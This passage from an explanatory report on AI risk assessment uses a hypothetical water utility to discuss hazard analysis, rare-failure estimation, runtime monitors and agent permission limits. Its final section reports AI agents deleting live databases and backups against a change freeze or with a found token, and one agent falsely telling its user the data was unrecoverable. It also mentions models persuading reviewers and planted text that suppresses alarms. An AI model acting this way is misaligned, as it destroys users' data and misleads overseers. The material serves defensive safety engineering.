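This is good evidence that a long list can omit the failure that matters most, but weaker evidence that STPA is generally better, because it concerns one accident at one plant and Leveson developed STPA. She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. Neither study was designed to test the methods on a learned model.

Counting hazards is a poor way to judge an analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) compared how five language models carried out STPA on the same three systems: a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. This difference came entirely from the analyst. The counts aren't enough to tell whether the longer list included a worse hazard or just divided the same ones more finely.

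Human experts vary too. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were experienced and well qualified, but the auditors still found clear gaps. The utility should therefore have someone outside the team check the analysis, whichever method it uses. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers involved outsiders earlier, asking people with an interest in the public good to help map who controls what. If the utility did the same, a hospital manager might point out that dialysis patients would be in danger long before the eight-hour limit.

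### Using an official list as a check

An existing list of risks can show whether an analysis has missed an entire subject. The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, led in December 2025 includes a table of ten AI risks in operational technology. Here is how they might apply to the utility:

| Risk in the guidance | What it could mean at the utility |
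|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An attacker alters the dosing model or the manuals behind the alarm assistant |
| Data quality | The model learns from years of inaccurate sensor readings |
| Model drift | The river changes until it no longer resembles the training data |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers can't tell why the model chose a low dose, so repairs take longer |
| Operator overload and needless downtime | False alarms distract staff or lead them to close a works |
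| Regulatory compliance | The utility can't show a regulator how the model reached its decisions |
| Dependency on AI | Staff forget how to dose by hand |
| Interoperability | The new model can't read data from an old sensor |
| Complexity | Extra software makes every fault harder to trace |
| Reliability | The alarm assistant invents a plausible but false reading |

The list would improve the worked analysis because the extracts above don't cover false alarms or lost skills. Either could turn a minor fault into a long interruption.

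But the agencies say the table is not exhaustive, and none of its ten entries is an outage of the computers, network or power that the AI needs. A team that relied on the table alone could overlook cloud failures and faulty updates that stop a service.

A general list also can't show how a particular plant's parts are connected. The utility could work through all ten risks without discovering that its alarm and its dosing model share a sensor. Thapa and colleagues make a related criticism of lists that sort AI risks by type of attack or stage of development. In their example of the misled grid operator, labels such as "data poisoning" describe parts of the event but don't explain how a bad recommendation strained neighbouring systems. It makes sense to do the analysis before using the checklist, because a team that starts with the checklist may stop when it reaches the end.

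### When a model can fail in countless ways

Some people may object that none of this can work for a general-purpose model. The dosing model produces one number, which can only be too high, too low, late or missing, but the alarm assistant produces text and could misreport several hundred alarms in more ways than anyone could list. Engineers also can't read its rules, because it learned from examples. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the theory behind STPA applies to systems built this way, and whether the method needs to change.

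Although the utility can't list all the model's internal errors, it only needs to list what the assistant can do to the water supply. The assistant affects the supply only through its summaries and draft work orders. A summary can leave out an alarm, include a false one, name the wrong works, give a serious alarm too little prominence or arrive late. A work order can send a crew to the wrong place or assign it the wrong job. This list is short and stays the same whether the cause is a misunderstood word, a corrupted manual or a new version of the model.

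Staff can turn each of these hazards into a constraint, such as "every low-chlorine alarm must reach the engineer within five minutes". They can test this without understanding how the model works, and enforce it by also sending those alarms straight to the control room screen. Mylius similarly argues that, although the inner workings of advanced AI models are a separate research subject, hazards also arise in the system around a model, where analysts can study them now.

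*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) tries this on the most advanced AI systems and identifies eight hazards. One of the resulting constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This is sensible but much harder to test than the five-minute rule, because it depends on knowing what the model can do. A list of hazards will be more useful for a model with a narrower job.

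The list can also miss hazards if the utility doesn't know everything the assistant can affect. If managers let it order chlorine or change pumping times, each new power brings new hazards, so the team has to repeat the analysis before enabling that power. The assistant's text can also have unintended effects. Mylius includes a case in which a model persuades a human reviewer to approve something suspicious, and a confident summary could similarly persuade a tired engineer to ignore a real alarm. For an agent that can browse the internet and run its own code, the list might contain only entries as vague as "harms another system", which give engineers very little to test.

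## Estimating how likely a worst case is

The fault tree for the water utility assumed that, at each works, the dosing model sets too low a dose during a flood once in 100 years. That rate was invented, and a real team would need evidence for it. A long run of correct doses would be evidence, but to support a rate this low, the run would have to last longer than anyone can wait.

### What a clean record proves

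Suppose that each time the model sets a dose, it has the same probability p of choosing a dangerous one, independent of its other choices. The probability of n settings in a row with no dangerous dose is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long run without a dangerous dose would be unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. They call the highest remaining p the 95% upper bound.

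After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure give a bound of about 3%, and a thousand give about 0.3%.

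To show that fewer than one setting in a million is dangerous, the utility therefore needs about three million clean settings. One works makes 288 a day, so it would need 28.5 years. Even at a rate of one in a million, the twelve works together would average more than one dangerous dose a year, because they make about 1.26 million settings annually. Supporting the fault tree's figure of once in 100 years would take 300 years of clean running at one works, or 25 years at all twelve if they were similar enough to count together.

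Even these figures are too optimistic, because the settings aren't independent. The river changes little between 10:00 and 10:05, so a day of correct doses in dry weather is closer to one trial than to 288. The number of different conditions the model has operated in matters more. If the twelve works have had 40 separate floods without a dangerous dose, the upper bound is 3/40, or 7.5% per flood, no matter how many millions of dry-weather settings are in the log.

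### Two classic results

Aircraft designers had to estimate how likely a worst case was decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The paper considers this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life.

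In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

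Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief with evidence, to work out what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior belief, the probability that a system with t₀ hours of clean running will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After ten years without a bad dose, such an observer would give the utility a 50% chance of another ten, and could be 95% confident about only the next six months or so. An observer who starts out confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of it comes from the starting belief, which needs its own evidence.

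A good development process provides little of that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of its n past projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier whose five past dosing models all succeeded, that is six in seven.

Testing a program, repairing it and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after engineers removed 23 bugs, but the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Repairs also add uncertainty, because a bad fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that testing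 can give confidence in a fix only through another long run without failure.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that makes decisions slowly, as the dosing model does, may be testable much faster than it operates. If a computer can check one setting in a tenth of a second, it can check three million in three and a half days instead of 28.5 years. The utility would then need three million realistic and varied river conditions and a reliable way of knowing the right dose for each.

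Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the question after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and reached a similar view. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers could be trusted. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at a fixed failure rate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

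### Making rare failures common in the test

Most of those three million tests would be wasted on easy conditions. Importance sampling runs more tests in hard conditions, then weights the results to correct for the imbalance. Suppose severe floods account for one setting in 1,000. The utility runs 10,000 simulated trials and makes half of them floods. Floods are then 500 times more common in the test than in reality, so each flood result gets a weight of 1/500. If ten of the flood trials produce a dangerous dose, the estimated rate is 10 × (1/500) ÷ 10,000, or two in a million. In 10,000 trials with floods at their real frequency, the utility would almost certainly see no dangerous doses.

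The method depends on guessing where the failures are. Suppose the model also fails in ordinary weather, once in 100,000 settings, for some reason nobody has considered. The 5,000 ordinary trials have about a 95% chance of missing this failure. If they miss it, the utility would report a failure rate of two in a million when the true rate was twelve in a million.

For a language model such as the alarm assistant, it is hard to find a version of the test in which the rare output is common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model until it often produces the rare output. They then weight each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A penalty during training keeps the copy from reaching the output by only one easy route.

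The researchers tried this on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Most were the appearance of a particular token (a word or piece of a word), because the researchers could calculate the true probability separately and check their estimates. For one group of events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, compared with about 92 million for plain sampling. Even including the computation used to train the copy, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient for such events.

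The saving shrank when the event was more complicated. When the event was three particular tokens appearing in any order, the saving was at most about elevenfold, and for the more common combinations the training took more computation than it saved. An omitted chlorine alarm is even more complicated, because a summary can leave it out in many different wordings. The larger of the two models had about 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and no output was longer than 50 tokens. The utility also couldn't retrain a copy of a model it only rents, so it would have to ask the provider to do it.

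### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. Suppose the utility wants to know how often residual chlorine falls below 0.3 milligrams per litre, starting from a target of 0.5. It simulates 1,000 days, and on 5% of them the level drops below 0.45. It copies the state of the works at those moments and restarts 1,000 simulations from there, of which 5% fall below 0.4. It then runs a third batch from the moments the level fell below 0.4, and 5% of those fall below 0.3. The probability of falling below 0.3 is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one day in 8,000.

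This took 3,000 simulated days and produced about 50 examples of the failure. Plain simulation would need about 400,000 days to produce as many. The 50 aren't fully independent, though, because several may descend from the same early day. The stages also have to be real steps towards the failure. If a faulty update halves the dose in a single step, days when chlorine was already slightly low are no more likely to lead to the failure than other days.

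Two recent papers adapt splitting to language models, and both show that its performance depends heavily on how progress towards the failure is measured. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) pauses the model at intervals while it writes, copies the unfinished texts that seem to be heading towards the failure, and drops some of the others. The estimate is correct on average whatever measure is used to sort the texts, but the choice of measure greatly affects efficiency. In the paper's main comparison, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best measure, which used the model's internal signals early on and a toxicity score later, was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling. With the toxicity score alone, the method was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because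 the opening words of a story are a poor guide to how it will end.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the internal activity of very small models and examines how to score the estimates. Some methods return exactly zero when they fail to find a rare event, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety. The paper proposes a score that stays finite for such zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. The paper's splitting method generally scored better when both errors counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted for much more. The utility would probably choose the older method to estimate the risk of unsafe water.

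### Searching for the likeliest path

Sometimes a team needs to know the most likely way a failure would happen more than it needs an estimate of the failure's probability. Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for the most likely path to failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how a learning program repeatedly chooses disturbances, the simulator plays out the next moment, and the program receives a reward based on whether a failure has occurred and how likely the disturbances were. The program doesn't need information about how the system under test works. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Ritchie Lee used the approach on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most likely routes to a mid-air near miss.

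At the utility, the program could choose the rainfall, the sensor errors and the pump delays. The search might find that ordinary rain with a slightly inaccurate sensor leads to unsafe water far more often than a record flood, which an engineer might expect to be the worst danger. The search doesn't show how often such failures happen in total, because a thousand less likely paths to failure could together be more probable than the most likely one. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which the utility could use to compare the dosing model before and after an update.

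### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

All these methods try to produce the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to estimate the failure's frequency from tests in which it may never happen. A request that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one if someone repeats it. The researchers measure that chance for each request, which gives much more information than a single pass or fail, and then examine how the highest chance rises as the number of requests grows.

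For example, let p be the probability that the alarm assistant omits a chlorine alarm when it summarises a given list. Suppose p is 0.1% for the riskiest list in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that the score −ln(−ln p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Here −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, so each tenfold increase in the number of lists multiplies it by two-thirds. Extending the line gives a p of about 5% for the riskiest list in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

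In experiments, the researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the requests asked Anthropic's Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

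They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all requests, which can be high even if no single request is very risky. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

These results assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones and that attackers don't adapt their requests to the model. The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the tests, so extending the line to billions of requests is untested. For most of their experiments, the researchers read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. Without that access, the utility would have to summarise each list thousands of times to measure a p of 0.1%.

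### Weighing the worst few per cent

An average can make two very different risks look the same. Suppose the utility is choosing between updating the dosing computers at all twelve works at once and updating them one works at a time, which takes longer and causes small interruptions every year. These invented figures show how many homes would lose water for a day:

| | Update all works at once | Update one works at a time |
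|---|---|---|
| 95 years in 100 | 0 | 500 a year |
| Four years in 100 | 1,000 a year | 500 a year |
| One year in 100 | 46,000 | 500 |
| Average over all years | 500 | 500 |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | 10,000 | 500 |

The last row is the conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For the first policy it is (4 × 1,000 + 46,000) ÷ 5 = 10,000 homes, twenty times the figure for the second policy. The overall average is the same for both policies, so a manager who looked only at that would miss the difference.

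The measure is only as accurate as the estimate of the rarest outcome. If the utility simulated 100 years, the simulation would have about a 37% chance of missing the year with 46,000 homes. The worst five years would then average around 800 homes instead of 10,000, and the riskier policy would look almost harmless.

### What breaks every estimate

A failure rate describes a particular model in particular conditions, and either can change. In the importance-sampling example, the rate of two dangerous doses in a million assumed that severe floods account for one setting in 1,000. If a wetter climate raises that to five in 1,000, the rate becomes ten in a million, even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

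The definition of a failure can also change. If a regulator raised the minimum chlorine level, the utility would have to count as failures some doses it had earlier passed as safe. Liu and colleagues found that two methods similar to importance sampling, tuned to a narrow definition of toxic text, missed about 60% of the probability when the researchers reused the samples for a much broader definition. Their own splitting method stayed close to the true value because it had always sampled from the original model.

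An update to the model resets the count. If the supplier replaces the dosing model after two million clean settings, those settings are evidence about a model that is no longer running. The utility would at least know about that update, but the company behind the alarm assistant can change the version without notice, and staff would go on quoting a figure for the old one. (Monitoring after deployment can reveal some of these changes.)

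These estimates don't hold against attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. A phrase that makes the alarm assistant drop a chlorine alarm might appear by chance in one list in a million, but someone who discovers it and plants it in the maintenance manuals can make the failure happen every time.

Splitting, stress testing and most importance sampling at a works would rely on a simulator. If its designers assumed that organic matter uses up chlorine more slowly than it really does, the simulated water will stay safe in floods that would make the real water unsafe. More runs will make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error. The utility can check the simulator against past floods, but the floods that matter most are worse than any on record.

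### Designing around a rate nobody can measure

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, yet states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini set out the remaining options in 2011. An organisation can decide not to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first.

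The utility can also change the design so that it no longer needs the number. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should build life-critical systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. This could mean adding a simple device with its own sensor that shuts off a water works by closing a valve whenever there is too little chlorine. Engineers could feed the device low-chlorine water 3,000 times on a test bench. If it closed the valve every time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 1,000.

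The model would still have to be fairly reliable, because at one dangerous setting in 1,000, the device would close each works every three or four days and drain the tanks. At one in 100,000, it would close each works about once a year, and under-treated water would get past both the model and the device about once in 100 million settings, provided that no single cause could make both fail. Supporting the one-in-100,000 figure would take 300,000 settings with no dangerous ones, which the twelve works could collect in 87 days, preferably in a wet season.

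## Limiting what a model or agent can do

In runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor overrides a complex untrusted controller before it can cause harm. For example, a device can close a valve when chlorine runs low, regardless of why the dosing model set a bad dose. Shutting down a treatment works is a crude override, because the tanks start to drain. The water utility would do better to switch the pump to a simpler controller, which keeps water flowing while staff find the fault.

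### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

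*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in one pass. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

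A chlorine dose is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody knows exactly how much chlorine the river water needs on a given day. Sha's solution is to check the state a command would leave the system in, rather than whether the command is correct. The monitor rejects any command that might put the system in a state from which the simple controller couldn't stabilise it, and allows the rest.

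His practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex, but its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle. The utility's backup could be a fixed rule that adds the same generous amount of chlorine to every litre. This would waste chlorine on clear days, but engineers could check the rule by hand.

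*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor and backup run on the same computer as that controller, an operating-system crash stops all three. The utility should therefore run the monitor and backup on separate hardware from the dosing model. Sha suggests building the simple controller directly into a circuit, where an operating-system fault can't affect it.

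### Switching while recovery is still possible

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition precisely. A state is admissible if it meets every safety limit, and an admissible state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. One common rule is to calculate how far the system could move in one time step, shrink the recoverable set by that distance, and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

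*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no driver could stop it in time. To stop before the wall, a car at distance d with braking deceleration a can travel no faster than √(2ad). With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop.

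Since 2014, some F-16 fighter aircraft have carried an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was a human pilot, but the monitor would work the same way with a learned model. This single rescue is good evidence that the design can work outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how often the system fails or intervenes needlessly.

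The monitor's predictions depend on equations for how the system moves, and if these are wrong it can switch too late. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. They injected faults into the main controller and measured how far the robot strayed before the backup brought it back. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, looking 0.05 seconds ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. The physical robot needed much longer:

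| How far ahead the monitor looked | Furthest the robot strayed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 metres |

With a look-ahead of half a second, the robot broke the limit only when the monitor was also choosing between two backup controllers. The drawback of a longer look-ahead is that the monitor takes control away earlier and more often. In a later test, the main controller was a neural network trained to copy a human driver, and the look-ahead was 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the backup stepped in about once per run. Three runs is a small test, but the finding about simulation applies widely. Engineers can prove a switching rule safe on paper and still find it too slow on real equipment.

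*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that when even the backup can't be verified in advance, checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands. Jäger and colleagues caution that checking everything during operation can take too long for a small computer with a strict deadline.

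### The dosing pump's eleven minutes

At each works, chlorinated water spends about an hour in a contact tank, where the chlorine has time to kill germs. Suppose an analyser just after the dosing point, separate from the sensor the model uses, measures chlorine every two minutes. After three bad readings in a row, the monitor hands the pump to the simple controller, and the changeover takes five minutes. If the model cuts the dose just after a reading, the sequence is:

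| Minutes after the dose falls | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | First bad reading |
| 4 | Second bad reading |
| 6 | Third bad reading, and the changeover starts |
| 11 | The simple controller is setting the dose |
| 60 | The first under-treated water reaches the end of the contact tank |

The monitor has 49 minutes to spare, but the switch corrects only the water that arrives after it. Eleven minutes' worth of under-treated water is still in the tank, so staff have to add chlorine at the outlet or send that water to waste before it leaves. If the analyser were at the outlet, under-treated water would already be entering the mains by the first bad reading.

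The hour is also an average. Some water takes a shorter path through a tank, and if the fastest water gets through in 25 minutes, the margin is only 14 minutes. The utility should calculate the margin from the shortest time, which it can measure by adding a harmless tracer to the water.

A reading has to count as bad before it falls to the legal or operating limit, because the water goes on losing chlorine in the tank. Suppose it loses up to 0.2 milligrams per litre there and the utility's limit is 0.3. Water that reads 0.4 just after dosing is above the limit but could leave at 0.2, so it is admissible but not recoverable without more chlorine. The trigger therefore has to be at least 0.5, and the utility might choose 0.55 to allow for errors in the analyser. Like the robot's equations, a trigger worked out for normal conditions can be wrong in an emergency. If a flood raises the loss to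 0.4, water that reads 0.55 will leave at 0.15.

Waiting for three bad readings in a row avoids needless switches. The analyser takes 720 readings a day, so if one in 1,000 is wrong by chance, a rule that acted on a single reading would cause about five false switches a week at each works. Three wrong readings in a row would happen about once in 3,800 years if the errors were independent, but a dirty analyser can give wrong readings all day. The drawback of waiting is that a bad setting the model corrects after five minutes may produce only two bad readings, too few to trigger a switch. A second rule could cover this by switching at once if any reading falls below 0.3.

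The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return control as soon as the state is safe from latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a set condition is met. Latching suits the utility because a model that has just set a dangerous dose may do so again. The utility could require a shift engineer to find the cause before returning the pump to the model. If the simple controller also fails, staff can still dose manually.

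### Other ways to limit a controller

Training a model to be safe doesn't impose a hard limit on what it does. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes learned controllers that add chlorine to a simulated pipe network every five minutes. Training balances five goals: fewer infections, fewer breaches of the chlorine limits, lower chlorine use, even levels across the network and smooth changes in dose. When a limit is only one of several goals, a controller may breach it slightly if doing so improves results on another goal, so the limit needs separate enforcement.

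The simplest way to limit a model is to fix the range of its outputs. If a water utility permits doses between one and five milligrams per litre and the model outputs eight, the software sends five to the pump. This limit is cheap and easy to test, and it prevents the largest errors, but it doesn't catch a wrong dose within the range. If the water needs four during a flood and the model sets two, the software allows it. Raising the minimum enough to block two would also block it on a clear day, when it may be correct.

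A shield takes the current conditions into account. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. A shield before the learning program gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while a shield after the program replaces only unsafe actions. The utility's shield could block any cut in the dose while the river is getting muddier.

Engineers calculate a shield from a model of the program's surroundings. This is easiest when the surroundings are simple, and a river is far harder to describe than a grid. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the work for small grid worlds in which a program has to avoid lava or an opponent. The shield against the opponent assumes that the opponent will make the worst possible moves, and the program learned to reach its goal without being caught.

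*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which programs trained behind a shield learned better than programs trained in the ordinary way, but broke the safety rules more often once the shield was removed. A plausible explanation is that the shielded programs had never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action. If a supplier trains the dosing model behind a shield, the utility should ask for the shield along with the model.

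A control barrier function is a formula for the system's margin of safety, and it limits how fast that margin can shrink. For chlorine, the margin h could be the level at the outlet minus 0.3. One version of the rule is that each new h must be at least 90% of the previous one. Starting from 0.2, the margin can fall to 0.18, then 0.162, then 0.146, but it never reaches zero. The smaller the margin, the less the model can reduce it in one step. At each step, a program finds the permitted dose closest to the model's output.

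*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal filter as one that steps in only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe. Jäger and colleagues list several ways real filters fall short of this. A suitable formula is hard to find for complicated equipment, and conflicting constraints may leave no permitted action. Near the limit, the filter can also switch on and off so rapidly that it wears out valves and motors.

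Another option is to use the old controller as a measure of acceptable risk. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) does this for keeping enough water in a tank. It lets a learned controller depart from the traditional one as long as its safety risk stays within a set multiple of the traditional controller's. The utility would know that the new system is not much riskier than one it already accepts, but if the old controller is unsafe, the new one could be too.

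### A separate trip

A safety instrumented system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It has its own sensor, simple logic and valve or switch, and plays no part in normal control. Process plants used these systems long before they used AI. Sharma and Pursiainen note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, covers putting such non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

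Suppose the dosing model and its backup together produce one dangerous demand a year at a works, when unsafe water will reach the mains unless something stops it. A trip that closes the outlet valve fails on one in 100 of these demands. Unsafe water is then expected to get out 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years. Across twelve such works, the rate is 0.12 times a year, or about once in eight years.

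A trip can easily be that unreliable in service even if it passed thousands of bench tests. Suppose its valve seizes once in 50 years on average and staff test it once a year. Each fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time. Testing it every three months would reduce this to 0.25%.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If 5% of the dangerous demands come from an event that also disables the trip, such as a flood in the room that houses both, the total becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595 a year. Unsafe water would get out about once in 17 years instead of once in 100. More frequent valve tests would barely help, because most of the remaining risk would come from the shared cause.

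Because a trip also closes the works, the simple controller should take over first, with the trip in reserve in case that fails too.

Runtime assurance makes updates easier because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the main controller changes. They add that engineers still need some confidence in that controller. A poor dosing model would keep triggering the backup, so the utility would be running on the fixed rule despite paying for AI.

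### Limiting an agent's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. It can take too many different actions for engineers to identify every dangerous one in advance, but operators can control which systems its commands reach.

Suppose the utility turns its alarm assistant into an agent that can send out repair crews, order chlorine and restart crashed dosing computers. Its permissions might look like this:

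| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read alarms | Allowed, from a copy sent out of the control network |
| Send out a repair crew | Only after the shift engineer approves |
| Order chlorine | At most one delivery a day |
| Restart a dosing computer | At most one works an hour |
| Delete a record | The record stays recoverable for 30 days |
| Change a dose, an alarm limit or the trip | Not possible with the agent's login |
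| Reach the backups | Not possible with the agent's login |

Giving the agent only the access its tasks require is called least privilege. The rate limits are useful because software can repeat a mistake quickly. If restarting a computer loads a faulty version of the dosing model, an agent with no limit could disable all twelve works within minutes. At one restart an hour, it would take four hours to disable four works, the most that staff can dose by hand, which leaves time to stop it. The daily limit on chlorine also helps if the agent repeats an order after an outage.

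CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to push data out of the control network to AI systems instead of giving those systems permanent access to the network. They also recommend that logs identify AI separately from staff and ordinary machines. If an agent has its own login, operators can revoke its access without locking anyone else out, and investigators can tell its actions from an engineer's.

Several recent incidents involved agents with more access than they needed. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin said he had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but it still had permission to make them.

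The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it himself. It also wrote a confession saying it had panicked. A language model can write a convincing confession whether or not it is true, so the logs are better evidence. NDTV quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that users could restore a backup with one click. The company said it would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

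A second deletion, in April 2026, also destroyed the backups. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation*, the agent hit a login problem during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", meaning that written instructions to a model can't replace limits in the infrastructure.

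TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains why one command did so much damage. The token the agent used carried broad permissions, the hosting company Railway required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, which gives staff time to cancel a command that would otherwise be irreversible. The startup, PocketOS, was fortunate that Railway could recover the data, because it had no such protection of its own.

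The cause of a third incident is disputed. The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let its Kiro coding agent make changes in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said a 13-hour interruption followed after the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages involving AI tools small but entirely foreseeable.

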